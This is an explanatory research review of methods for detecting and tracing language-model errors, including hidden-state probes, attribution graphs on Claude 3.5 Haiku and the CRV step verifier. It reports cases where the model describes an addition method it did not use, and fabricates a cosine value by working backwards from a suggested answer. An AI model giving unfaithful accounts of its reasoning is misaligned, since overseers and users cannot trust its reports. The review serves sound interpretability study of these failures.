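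Rathmayr and colleagues trained the probe on 15,090 labelled responses from RAGTruth and tested it on 2,700 others, written by GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2. With four observers of 3 to 14 billion parameters, the AUROC ranged from 0.879 to 0.894. Pooling the six generators inflates these figures, because their error rates ran from 9% to 56% and a probe can raise its score by recognising a generator that often fails. When they scored each generator separately, the 14B observer's AUROC fell from 0.894 to an average of 0.857. Leaving a generator out of the training data lowered the AUROC by at most about 0.02.

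The probe also did much better than asking the observer directly. When the researchers asked each observer whether any part of the response was unsupported and used the probability of "Yes" as the score, the AUROC ranged from 0.418 to 0.728. This comparison favours the probe, which was trained on thousands of labelled examples, whereas the observers were given a single untuned prompt with no examples.

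Without further training, the probe's AUROC on HaluEval, a different benchmark, was 0.837 to 0.943 for question answering but only 0.643 to 0.704 for summaries. Its training data, RAGTruth, also contains summaries, so training on the same type of task was not enough for the probe to work well on HaluEval's summaries.

An observer can detect unsupported claims by comparing the response with the passages, since both are in its input. Questions without passages are harder because the observer must rely on facts from its own training. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) tested this on trivia questions, using Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models to check each other's answers. Probes worked across models, including between the two families. Small observers generally did worse on answers from stronger models, and the observer's size appeared to matter more than whether it had written the answer. The paper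 also found some benefit from patterns specific to the generator.

Belikova and Rykov warn that an observer's hidden states are a different signal from the generator's and should not be treated as equivalent. The difference matters most when a researcher wants to explain an error. The observer only reads the finished response, so its hidden states cannot have caused the mistake. A linear probe on those states can still detect errors accurately without access to the generator's internal computation.

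The same may be true of a probe on the generator itself. By the last token of a solution, the generator has processed everything it wrote, much as an observer would. In the cow problem, a high error score at the end could reflect the mistaken 30 in the written solution rather than whatever led the model to write it.

To separate the two, a researcher could train one probe on the generator and another on an equally capable observer, using the same text and labels. Rathmayr and colleagues did not run this comparison. If the generator's probe did better, the difference might come from the generator's own failure or from features of its style. Even a clear advantage would show only that the signal correlates with the error, not that the error depended on it.

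## False answers about people in Claude 3.5 Haiku, traced through an attribution graph

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the company released in October 2024, produced a range of outputs, and tested their explanations by changing the model's computation. In one case, they asked for a paper by a well-known AI researcher, and the model gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. Their explanation covers why the model answered instead of declining, but not why it gave that particular title.

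### How to build an attribution graph

Tracing requires units that a person can recognise. A single neuron in an MLP block usually responds to several unrelated things, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda therefore proposed using transcoders. A transcoder replaces an MLP block and has many more internal units, called features, but only a few are active at a time.

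Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper to the Haiku study, describe the procedure that both papers use:

1. Train the transcoder on the model's own activations. Each feature computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state and becomes active only if the sum passes a threshold. Each active feature then adds its own vector, scaled by its activity, to the estimated MLP output. Training minimises the squared difference between the estimated and real outputs, plus a penalty on activity that keeps most features at zero.
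2. Substitute the transcoder for the MLP blocks, leaving the attention blocks in place.
3. Run one prompt and record which features are active at each token.
4. At each layer and token, add back whatever the transcoder missed, as a fixed quantity called an error node. The corrected substitute then gives exactly the same output as the model on this prompt.
5. Compute how much each feature, input token and error node contributed to every later feature and to the output.
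6. Prune the graph, keeping only the nodes and links with the most influence on the output.

The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. It was a cross-layer transcoder, meaning each feature takes its input at one layer but can contribute to the estimated MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

The links in step 5 are simple because Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns fixed. An attention pattern determines how much information each token receives from each earlier token. With the patterns fixed, the input to every feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The link from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

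A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t),

where a(s) is the activity of the source on this prompt and w(s→t) is the combined strength of the direct routes between the two. A negative link means that the source held the target back. Error nodes have outgoing links but no incoming ones, so a researcher who follows a path back to an error node can go no further.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. To rank the nodes, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the links, rescale the links into each node so that they sum to 1, and multiply the values along each path to the output. If the output gets 0.6 of its input from feature X, and X gets half of its own input from feature Z, that path gives Z an influence of 0.3. A node's total influence is the sum of its influence along all paths. The default settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, which typically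 cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of links by a factor of about 500.

Researchers then label each remaining feature by hand, by looking at texts that activate it, and manually group features that play a similar role on the prompt. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that an experienced user needs one to two hours to get the overall picture from a graph, not counting the experiments that follow. In those experiments, researchers intervene on groups of features in the original model. This step is essential because the graph describes only the substitute model.

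### Why the model answered instead of declining

Training a model only to predict text does not discourage it from guessing. Given an unfinished sentence about which sport Michael Batkin plays, without the usual chat format, Haiku completed it with "Pickleball". It had no information about anyone of that name, but such a sentence normally ends with a sport. When Lindsey and colleagues put the question in chat format and asked for a one-word answer, Haiku generated an apology and a statement that it could not find a definitive record of him.

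In the graph for this apology, features related to sport push the model towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them. These "can't answer" features are also active in other texts where an assistant says it lacks information or questions the premise of a request. They get direct input from features that respond to the chat format, whatever the question, so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names, which are also active by default whenever a name appears, add to this input.

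The model answers "Basketball" when asked about Michael Jordan. Features specific to Jordan activate the feature groups that Lindsey and colleagues call "known answer" and "known entity", which suppress the "can't answer" features.

An example with invented numbers shows how this arrangement can fail. Suppose a "can't answer" feature becomes active when its input exceeds 1. The chat format adds 3 to that input, and a "known answer" feature subtracts twice its own activity. For Batkin, the "known answer" feature has an activity of 0, so the input is 3 and the model declines. For Jordan, the activity is 2, so the input is 3 − 4 = −1 and the model answers. If another name brings the activity to 1.2, the input is 3 − 2.4 = 0.6, which is below the threshold, so the model answers even if it has learned only the person's name and field.

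Lindsey and colleagues suspected that this had happened with Andrej Karpathy, who is known for his work on deep learning. When they asked the model to name one of his papers, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a well-known paper in that field that he did not write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of their co-authors, the model declined to answer. Several features that had suppressed the refusal for Jordan were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. None of the "known answer" features was active for Batson.

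The researchers tested the account by changing these features on each prompt.

| Question about | Normal output | Change to the features | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | declines | strengthen "known answer" and "known entity" | names a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | suppress "known answer" | sometimes gives a word such as "Hypothetical" |
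| Michael Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | activate "unknown name" | does not decline |
| A paper by Josh Batson | declines | strengthen "known answer" | makes up an answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | false title | suppress "known answer" and "known entity" | eventually declines |

The last row matters most for explaining the error. As the researchers suppressed the familiarity features, the "can't answer" features became more active, and the model eventually stopped giving a false title. The Batson experiment produced the reverse effect, and a stronger change had a larger effect. These results are much better evidence of what caused the error than a correlation between familiarity and false answers.

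The third row doesn't fit as well. If the "unknown name" features contribute to declining, one might expect activating them for Jordan to make the model decline, but it did not. The other changes had interesting effects only when they were large compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

### How much of the error the graph explains

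The Karpathy case reaches the third of the five levels, dependence, and part of the fourth, mechanism. The false answer depended on features that are normally active for familiar names, and the graph shows a plausible route by which those features allowed the model to answer. Identifying the answer as false required knowledge from outside the model about who wrote the paper.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model chose the title as a plausible guess from Karpathy's field, but their experiments concern the refusal, so the choice remains unexplained. None of the changes in the table made the model name a paper by him. Suppressing the "known answer" features also interfered with the correct answer about Jordan, so this intervention changes how readily the model answers without supplying the missing fact. Suppressing them is closer to doubling the rate in the library program than to correcting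 the calendar.

The label "known answer" may also overstate what the features do. Lindsey and colleagues say it is unclear whether the mechanism reflects anything deeper than a guess, based on the name, about what the model is likely to know. Rewording the question, as *HACK* does, would help show whether the model can name one of Karpathy's real papers in other contexts. If it can, the model failed to retrieve a fact it had, and it would be wrong to say that it recognized the name without knowing the fact.

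For the fifth level, origin, there is only a reasonable but untested explanation. Training on ordinary text rewards plausible guesses, and later training in the role of an assistant teaches the model to decline to answer. The model then has to suppress that habit for questions it can answer, and a familiar name is an imperfect sign that it can. Testing this explanation would require comparing versions of the model from different stages of training, or training it differently.

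The case also shows why tracing an error is harder than tracing a correct answer. The false title appeared because the "can't answer" features were inactive, and an attribution graph normally contains only active features. A graph of the Karpathy prompt alone would therefore have omitted the most relevant features. Ameisen and colleagues found them by pairing prompts about known and unknown people, then focusing on features active in at least one prompt of each pair. This works when a researcher already suspects what failed to happen, but the team has no general way to find the relevant inactive features among tens of millions.

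Work on another model gives some independent support for the familiar-name mechanism. Ferrando and colleagues, whom Lindsey and colleagues cite, used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into features but do not imitate the computation between layers. They found features for known and unknown entities in Google's small Gemma 2 2B and confirmed with interventions that these affected the model's behaviour. The original tests were in English only, according to *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a forum post that extends the work to other languages. In the post's Arabic tests, Gemma confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and steering still worked on this wrong answer. This fits the idea that recognising a name is separate from having the right fact.

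### When the model describes a method it did not use

Asking a model how it reached an answer is easier than tracing a graph, but its explanation may not match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for 36 + 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how, its explanation described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and then add the tens. The graph contains no sign of this method.

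The graph has two main paths instead. One works with approximate sizes, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to give a sum near 92. The other works with the last digits. A feature that acts like an entry in an addition table responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and leads to features for sums ending in 5. A sum that is near 92 and ends in 5 must be 95. The same kinds of features appeared when the question was in chat format, where the model gave its false description.

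Experiments on the original model support the separation between the paths. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 but kept the sum about the right size. When they suppressed the feature for the 9, the model answered 91, although the same reasoning would predict 92, so they warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

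The addition feature also works outside arithmetic problems. It is active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the publication year. Volumes count from 1959, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the feature for adding 6 and 9 with the feature for adding 9 and 9 changed the predicted year to 1998. This is stronger evidence of a mechanism than the first experiment alone, since the change had the expected effect on a different kind of input.

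According to Lindsey and colleagues, the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through whatever adjustments improved its predictions. The description is unfaithful even though the method it describes is correct. If the sum had been wrong, a checker who trusted the description might have looked for a mistake in carrying the 1, a step the model may never have performed.

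In a related case, the model made up a step in a calculation. The problem was to find the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot compute directly, and then multiply it by 5. The prompt also included a person's final answer of 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. In the graph, the 0.8 comes from the suggested 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5, so the model had worked backwards by computing 4/5. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 and for dividing by 5 each moved the output away from 0.8.

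Part of this finding can be established without looking inside the network. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's written reasoning consistently ended at the new one, so the output depended on the suggestion. On a similar problem that required the square root of 0.64, the model reached the correct answer regardless of the suggestion. The graph also shows the operation that turned the suggestion into the false cosine. It doesn't show why the model used the suggestion, because that depends on attention.

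### What produced the word "Wait"

Reasoning models often write "Wait" after proposing an answer, as if they had noticed a possible mistake. Zhang and colleagues used such words to divide chains of thought into separate attempts. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) examined what leads a model to write "Wait".

They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version that DeepSeek had trained further on the solutions of a larger reasoning model. At each layer they kept the original model's MLP block and trained a small transcoder, called an adapter, to supply the difference:

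MLP(original) + adapter ≈ MLP(reasoning model).

Each of the adapter's 229,000 features therefore represents a change that the further training made. The adapters were fairly accurate, and the adapted model's most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's at 9% to 14% of positions, depending on how many features were active.

Hu and colleagues then gave the adapted model a competition problem, which was to find the sum of all bases b above 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. These numbers equal b + 7 and 9b + 7, and the solutions are b = 21 and b = 49. After about 1,100 tokens the model correctly gave the sum as 70, and the most likely next token was "Wait".

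The largest contributions to "Wait" came from features that promote words of hesitation. Some of their input came from features that respond only to fixed formatting tokens in the prompt, and the rest came directly from the input tokens. Earlier words of hesitation in the text also contributed. The 70, the answer the model appeared to be doubting, made no meaningful contribution, and no adapter feature seemed to check the answer or express uncertainty. The graphs were similar when the model wrote "Wait" in the middle of its reasoning and when a typo in the prompt seemed to have confused it.

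To test this on whole solutions, Hu and colleagues used fixed rules to select 4,812 hesitation features and 811 formatting features. They removed these features from the adapted model. They also added them to a hybrid model that had the reasoning model's attention but the original MLP blocks, and that almost never wrote "Wait".

| Model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Adapted model | 5.5 |
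| Without hesitation features | 1.5 |
| Without hesitation and formatting features | 0.5 |
| Hybrid with formatting features only | 0.2 |
| Hybrid with hesitation features only | 1.5 |
| Hybrid with both | 8.2 |

The researchers selected the hesitation features because they promote such words, so the second row is unsurprising. The effect of combining the two groups is more informative because, according to the graph, the formatting features should act through the hesitation features. Changing 50,000 randomly chosen features had a smaller effect than changing these 5,623.

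Removing both groups shortened solutions by more than half and left accuracy unchanged on three of four benchmarks. On the fourth, the 2025 AIME competition, accuracy fell from 26% to 20%. If that drop is real, some of the rechecking was useful even though no check triggered it, since a model can write "Wait" out of habit and then find a mistake while rechecking.

The absence of 70 from the graph is also weaker evidence than a direct experiment would be. The adapters cover only what training changed in the MLP blocks, and Hu and colleagues leave changes to attention unexplained, so the adapters could have missed a check that relied on attention. Still, "Wait" doesn't show that the model has detected an error, since it appeared in this example even though the answer was right.

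### How often tracing works, and how closely the substitute matches

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, so they show that particular mechanisms exist but not how common they are. They traced only one naturally occurring false answer, the Karpathy error, through the familiar-name mechanism, which isn't enough to estimate what share of Haiku's false answers arise this way.

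The substitute is also far from a perfect copy. Ameisen and colleagues ran it without error nodes on a small 18-layer research model, where its most likely next token matched the original's about 50% of the time. They tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with a confidence below 80%, so agreement on ordinary text, which has many easy tokens, would be higher. For Haiku, they report the error in reproducing the MLP outputs, which was 21.7%, compared with about 11.5% for the 18-layer model (0% would be a perfect copy).

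Error nodes make the substitute's outputs match the model's exactly by construction, so the match isn't evidence that the two work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by changing both and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction, and the discrepancies grew considerably from layer to layer. They also ranked pairs of features by how strongly the graph connected them and by how much suppressing one changed the other in the original model, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.72. A graph is therefore a fairly good guide to which features affect each other, but a poorer guide to the effects of a change many layers away.

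Some of the interventions are not fully independent tests of the graph, because the method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that direct effects before that layer agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat effects on the model's output as the most important evidence. They usually tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect, so the results show that a group of features can change the output but probably overstate how much the group normally matters.

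Researchers can also mislabel features. Addition is unusually easy to study because they can run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and see exactly when each feature is active. Ameisen and colleagues found that they had misread several addition features when they had only text examples. For instance, they had mistaken the feature for adding 6 and 9 for one that covers any sum ending in 5. They expect more such mistakes in labels for vaguer concepts, such as an unknown person.

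### What the graphs leave out about attention

A graph with fixed attention patterns shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved, which for some questions is most of what needs explaining. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The model correctly chose B. The graph traced this answer mainly to a feature on the tokens after the letter B in the prompt, but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. Further experiments found three features that seem to mark the correct option and play a crucial part, but the researchers could only guess how the model uses them to direct its attention.

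A researcher who traced a wrong multiple-choice answer in the same way might learn only that the model wrote C because it had attended to option C. This is a serious gap, because multiple-choice tests are among the most common ways of measuring language models. A joint report by Lindsey, Ameisen and others has since described an extension of the method that accounts for attention. The report also covers attempts to repeat the original findings.

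### Replications on smaller models

The joint report, by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind, describes several independent versions of the method. One is a free library that can trace Gemma 2 2B, a small Llama model and Qwen3-4B. Users of the website Neuronpedia had already made more than 7,000 graphs when the report appeared. The new graphs reproduced many of the original findings, but some parts were uninterpretable or missing. In many cases, there were so many error nodes that they hid the important paths.

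The clearest replication concerns a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues had found that features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which help to produce "Austin". They had also found a direct route from Dallas to Austin. Gemma 2 2B also had both routes. The models in these replications are much smaller than Haiku, and the report describes their behaviours and mechanisms as often less interesting. The study of "Wait", from February 2026, also used a small model, with only 7 billion parameters. These results do not establish that the familiar-name mechanism works the same way in larger or newer models.

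### Different circuits for the same behaviour

Two tracing methods can give different accounts of the same behaviour. In *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, Goodfire studied how GPT-2 chooses a later year to complete a sentence about a war that began in 1711. Its graph contained many narrow rules, such as a feature that is active only when the starting year ends in a number close to 11. According to Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, this differs somewhat from the circuit earlier researchers found for the same task using other methods. They also give the example of addition, where other researchers have evidence that models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry, whereas attribution graphs contain tables of digit pairs. These descriptions may be partly compatible, since a transcoder can break one smooth structure into many separate features.

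A harder problem is that a transcoder can reproduce a network's output through a different computation from the one the network uses. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small artificial network whose real computation is known. The transcoder replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations, so its explanation matched the network's behaviour but did not show how the network produced it. The usual penalty on active features encouraged this replacement.

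The Dallas example shows how this could happen in a language model. Suppose the model activates Texas in an early layer and uses it to produce Austin in a later one. A cross-layer feature for Dallas can contribute to both layers, so it can produce the same outputs without a Texas feature, and one active feature incurs a smaller penalty than two. The study also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where single-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes led to sharply different explanations of the same behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues had seen a milder difference. For a prompt about Copenhagen, a single-layer transcoder gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, while the cross-layer version collapsed them into features at the first layer.

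When two such accounts both fit the output, an intervention can sometimes show which is right. If the model reaches Austin only by a direct route from Dallas, changing its features for Texas should not affect the answer. Lindsey and colleagues replaced those features with features for California, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". Haiku therefore did use the intermediate step, although it may also use a direct route.

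The experiments on familiar names provide similar evidence that the "known answer" features affect whether Haiku declines to answer. They do not show how many steps there are between recognising Karpathy's name and suppressing the refusal, because a different transcoder might divide that path differently.

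## Wrong arithmetic steps in Llama 3.1 8B, detected from the shape of attribution graphs

Reading attribution graphs by hand is too slow for routine checking, so Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV) uses a classifier. Zhao and colleagues released the method in October 2025 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. CRV reduces the graph behind each reasoning step to a list of statistics, such as the number of active features and the density of the links between them. The classifier then learns from labelled examples which values tend to accompany wrong steps. CRV beat every output-based and hidden-state method in the paper's comparison on all three kinds of problem tested. This result is the main evidence that tracing improves detection, and it depends on how the steps were labelled, which methods CRV was compared with and what the statistics include.

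### How the researchers labelled the steps

Zhao and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write step-by-step solutions to three sets of problems. Two sets were artificial. One contained true-or-false expressions built from "and", "or" and "not", and the other contained arithmetic expressions that used single-digit numbers with addition, subtraction and multiplication. Each expression had 3, 5, 7 or 10 operators. The third set was the test portion of GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. The researchers could not use existing collections of labelled reasoning because their method needs the internal state of the model that wrote the step.

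The researchers labelled each step of the artificial problems in two ways. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, classified the step as correct or incorrect. Separately, the researchers prompted the 8B model to write the expression that remained after the step, and a program checked whether it still had the right value. For example, after "3 + 5 = 8" in (3 + 5) × 2, the remaining expression should be 8 × 2. The researchers kept only the steps on which the two labels agreed. For the word problems, they used only the larger model's labels.

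The researchers also discarded everything after the first wrong step in a solution. In one example, the model turned an expression of the form "not (A or B)" into "(not A) or B", and then evaluated the new expression correctly. Those later steps are locally correct but apply to the wrong expression, so it's unclear how to label them.

Four of the researchers checked the judge on about 700 steps from the artificial problems. The human and machine labels agreed on 84.1% of steps, but chance alone would have produced about 78.5% agreement because most steps are correct. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance as κ = (p − e)/(1 − e), where p is the observed agreement and e the agreement expected by chance. It was only 0.26 here, compared with 0.42 between pairs of humans. Most disagreements concerned steps after a first error, which the final dataset omits, and the program provides a second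 check on the artificial problems. For both reasons, the labels there are probably more accurate than one would expect from a kappa of 0.26. The word problems lack this second check, although the researchers reviewed a substantial part of those labels by hand.

The counts also cast doubt on the labels for the word problems. The researchers cut each solution off at its first wrong step, so a solution can contribute at most one. Of the dataset's 8,737 steps, 6.6%, or about 577, are labeled wrong, but the model gave a wrong final answer to only 319 of the 1,319 problems. At least 258 of the steps labeled wrong must therefore come from solutions that ended in the right answer. Some of these may be real mistakes that the model corrected or that did not affect the answer, and some may be correct steps that the judge rejected.

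For arithmetic, the mismatch is in the opposite direction. The reported accuracies imply about 9,250 wrong answers to 40,000 expressions. Each wrong answer should have a first wrong step, but the dataset contains only about 1,900 such steps. Either the agreement rule removed most of the errors or the dataset covers only some of the expressions. If the rule removed them, the remaining errors are the clearest ones, which may also be the easiest to detect.

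### From a graph to a score

CRV follows the general tracing procedure used on Claude 3.5 Haiku, but with a separate transcoder for each of Llama's 32 layers instead of a cross-layer transcoder. Each transcoder has 131,072 features, 128 of which are active for any given token. CRV builds and prunes one graph per step, then computes three groups of statistics from it.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
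| Global | number of active features; probability of the most likely next token; entropy of the next-token distribution |
| Node | mean, maximum and spread of feature activity; average influence on the output; influence of the error nodes; number of active features in each layer |
| Topology | number and strength of links; density; how far influence runs through a few hubs; shortest path from an input token to the output |

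Density is the share of possible links that are present. Five nodes allow 20 directed links, so a graph with five nodes and six links has a density of 0.3.

The classifier uses gradient boosting, which adds the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier trees. It estimates the probability that the step is wrong. For the artificial problems, Zhao and colleagues trained it on a random 80% of the data and tested it on the rest.

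### Detection results and false alarms

The table compares CRV with the best rival on each measure, which is not always the same method.

| Measure | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, CRV | 0.7587 | 0.9247 | 0.7017 |
| AUROC, best rival | 0.5881 | 0.7645 | 0.6255 |
| AUPR, CRV | 0.010 | 0.289 | 0.143 |
| AUPR, best rival | 0.004 | 0.056 | 0.108 |
| FPR@95, CRV | 0.792 | 0.371 | 0.796 |
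| FPR@95, best rival | 0.884 | 0.633 | 0.863 |

The arithmetic result is by far the strongest, with CRV's AUPR at roughly 24 times the chance level. The advantage also holds among problems with the same number of operators, so it doesn't come only from distinguishing long expressions from short ones. The test set for the Boolean problems contains only about 50 wrong steps, which gives the AUROC a standard error of around 0.04, but CRV's lead over the best rival method is still larger than chance would easily produce.

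Even the arithmetic detector would raise many false alarms in use. Of 10,000 arithmetic steps, 120 (1.2%) would be wrong. A threshold that catches 95% of the errors would flag 114 of these, along with about 3,660 (37.09%) of the 9,880 correct steps. The same calculation gives worse results for the other two sets.

| Per 10,000 steps | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps | 20 | 120 | 660 |
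| Wrong steps caught | 19 | 114 | 627 |
| False alarms | about 7,900 | about 3,660 | about 7,440 |
| Share of flagged steps that are wrong | 0.2% | 3.0% | 7.8% |

A person who checked every arithmetic step that CRV flags would look at about 33 steps for each real error. CRV is more useful for identifying steps that are probably correct. It leaves most steps unflagged, about 6,220, and only six of those are wrong, an error rate of 0.1% compared with 1.2% overall. This fits what Zhao and colleagues found when they plotted the statistics in two dimensions. Wrong steps lay inside the region that correct steps occupy, while some correct steps lay in a region with no errors.

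A higher threshold would give far fewer false alarms but miss more errors. The precision figures also depend on the 1.2% rate of wrong steps, which the labelling procedure may have lowered. If wrong steps are more common in the model's ordinary output, a larger share of the flags would be correct, provided CRV detects the errors missing from the dataset equally well.

### Were the rival methods strong enough?

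A linear probe and a small neural network, both trained on hidden states with the same labels, did surprisingly badly, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.56 on all three sets. Zhao and colleagues searched all 32 layers for the best one, and on the Boolean and GSM8K problems they chose layer 0, the token embeddings, where each vector depends only on its token. Averaging those vectors gives little more than a count of the words in the step. If that was the most informative layer, either the later layers contain almost no information about errors or the probes failed to extract it.

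More likely, the probe failed to extract the information. The researchers averaged the hidden states over the whole step, so information present at one important token could get lost among dozens of others. A probe on the last token alone did slightly worse, but that token may not be the important one. In "14 + 7 = 21", for example, the model has to produce the sum at the equals sign, which comes before the last token.

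*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) trained two probes on the internal activations of Google's Gemma 2 2B as it added pairs of three-digit numbers. The model got half of the sums wrong. One probe predicted the first digit of the model's answer, and the other predicted the first digit of the correct answer. In the late layers, both probes were right more than 90% of the time. Flagging a sum whenever the two predictions disagreed detected errors with over 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. On 685 addition steps from school word problems, error detectors of this kind reached 80% to 90% accuracy.

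The results also depended on the form of the probe. Sun and colleagues found that late layers arrange the digits roughly in a circle, so their circular probe projects the hidden state onto a plane and converts its angle θ into a digit, ŷ = 10θ/2π. An angle of 216 degrees, for example, gives 6. This probe worked about as well as a neural network on plain sums, while a linear probe that directly predicted the digit's value failed at every layer. A weak result from one kind of probe is therefore poor evidence that the hidden state lacks the information.

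Their results do not show that a better probe would match CRV, because the errors are different. Gemma's errors were wrong sums, but some of Llama's wrong steps contain no wrong calculation. For example, Llama wrote "7 × 14 = 98" where it should first have added. A probe that compares the model's product with the true product would classify this step as correct. Errors are also rarer in the Llama data, at about one in eighty arithmetic steps, compared with half of Gemma's sums.

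Zhao and colleagues restricted the output-based methods even more severely. All five scores used only the probabilities at the last token of a step, which are the probabilities of whatever follows the completed step. The model's uncertainty about 98 would have appeared earlier, when it generated that number. Averaging over the step, or using its least certain token, might have caught this. They also didn't test a classifier trained on the step's text, length or position. Such a classifier could do well on the word problems without recognising any mistake. The judge had instructions to mark introductions and plain restatements as correct, so telling these from calculations would be enough to improve the classifier's ranking of steps.

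One comparison does support CRV. With logistic regression in place of gradient boosting, the graph statistics still had AUROCs of 0.76 on Boolean problems, 0.90 on arithmetic and 0.74 on GSM8K. The linear probe is also a logistic regression, so CRV's more complex classifier does not explain the gap between the two methods. Information about errors was much easier to extract from the graph statistics than from averaged hidden states.

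### How much comes from tracing

Only the influence scores and the topology require a graph, because they depend on how one component contributed to another. The probability and entropy of the next token are the same quantities that black-box methods use. The activity of the features and their number in each layer come from the transcoders and don't use the graph's links, except in the pruning that selects which features to count. This makes them close to gray-box evidence by this report's definitions.

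Zhao and colleagues removed each group in turn on the arithmetic problems.

| Statistics used | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| All three groups | 0.9247 | 0.371 |
| Without topology | 0.9089 | 0.392 |
| Without global statistics | 0.8962 | 0.445 |
| Without node statistics | 0.8831 | 0.491 |

Removing topology, the group that describes the shape of the graph most directly, reduces performance the least. Shape may still be informative, because the groups overlap and each can make up for the loss of another. The table doesn't show how well a classifier would do with feature activity and output probabilities alone. If it came close to 0.92, the performance would be due mostly to the transcoders, and the tracing would add little. CRV still needs this kind of test, which Li, Ma and Wang applied to hidden states.

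The signal could also come from the error nodes, since their influence is one of the statistics. Transcoders tend to reproduce unusual activations less well, so a classifier could learn that wrong steps come with a large unexplained remainder. That would be a useful warning sign, but it would come from the part of the computation that the graph does not explain.

The choice of token also limits what the graph describes. CRV builds the graph at the last token of the step, so for a step that ends in "7 × 14 = 98", it traces how the model predicts the text after 98. By then the mistake is part of the input, as it is for the observer models that only read a finished response. A graph that shows why the model multiplied would have to start from the token where the model selected that operation.

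The researchers did test an earlier graph, built at the end of the previous step.

| AUROC | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph before the step | 0.687 | 0.860 | 0.703 |
| Graph after the step | 0.759 | 0.925 | 0.702 |

The earlier graph cannot reflect the written mistake, because the model had not yet made it. Its AUROC of 0.86 on arithmetic shows that the model's state before the step already predicts the error fairly well. That state could contain part of the cause, or it could reflect only that a difficult step is coming. Bulut identified the same ambiguity in probes. On GSM8K, waiting until the model had finished the step did not improve AUROC.

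### Transfer between tasks, and the cost

If wrong reasoning had one characteristic shape, a classifier trained on one kind of problem should work on the others. Mostly it didn't.

| Training data | Tested on Boolean | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.444 |
| Arithmetic | 0.616 | 0.925 | 0.570 |
| GSM8K | 0.458 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| All three | 0.652 | 0.905 | 0.706 |

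The transfer from arithmetic to GSM8K is the most informative, because GSM8K's school word problems are largely arithmetic. The classifier scored 0.5704 on it, below the 0.6255 of the energy score, which needs no training. On two of the transfers the classifier scored below 0.5, which means it tended to rank correct steps as more suspicious than wrong ones.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that failures in different tasks have different computational patterns. That may be right, but the table would look much the same if the statistics depended mainly on the format of the text. Longer prompts and ordinary sentences probably change the number of active features and the density of the graph, whether or not a step is wrong. A threshold learned on bare expressions would then be useless on word problems. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could rewrite the arithmetic expressions as sentences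 and test the original classifier on them.

A single classifier trained on all three sets nearly matched the specialists on arithmetic and GSM8K but lost about 0.11 on Boolean problems. The gain of 0.0045 on GSM8K is too small to show that training on Boolean problems helped with word problems.

The researchers say CRV also takes orders of magnitude more compute than other detectors, and they do not propose it as a practical checker. They trained the transcoders on 10 billion tokens using 32 Nvidia H200 processors, and every step needs its own graph. They tested one model, which has 8 billion parameters and had not been trained to produce the long, self-correcting reasoning of newer systems. They leave open whether the results extend to larger models or other architectures. They also acknowledge that transcoders and attribution graphs only approximate the model's computation.

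### Does the classifier explain an error?

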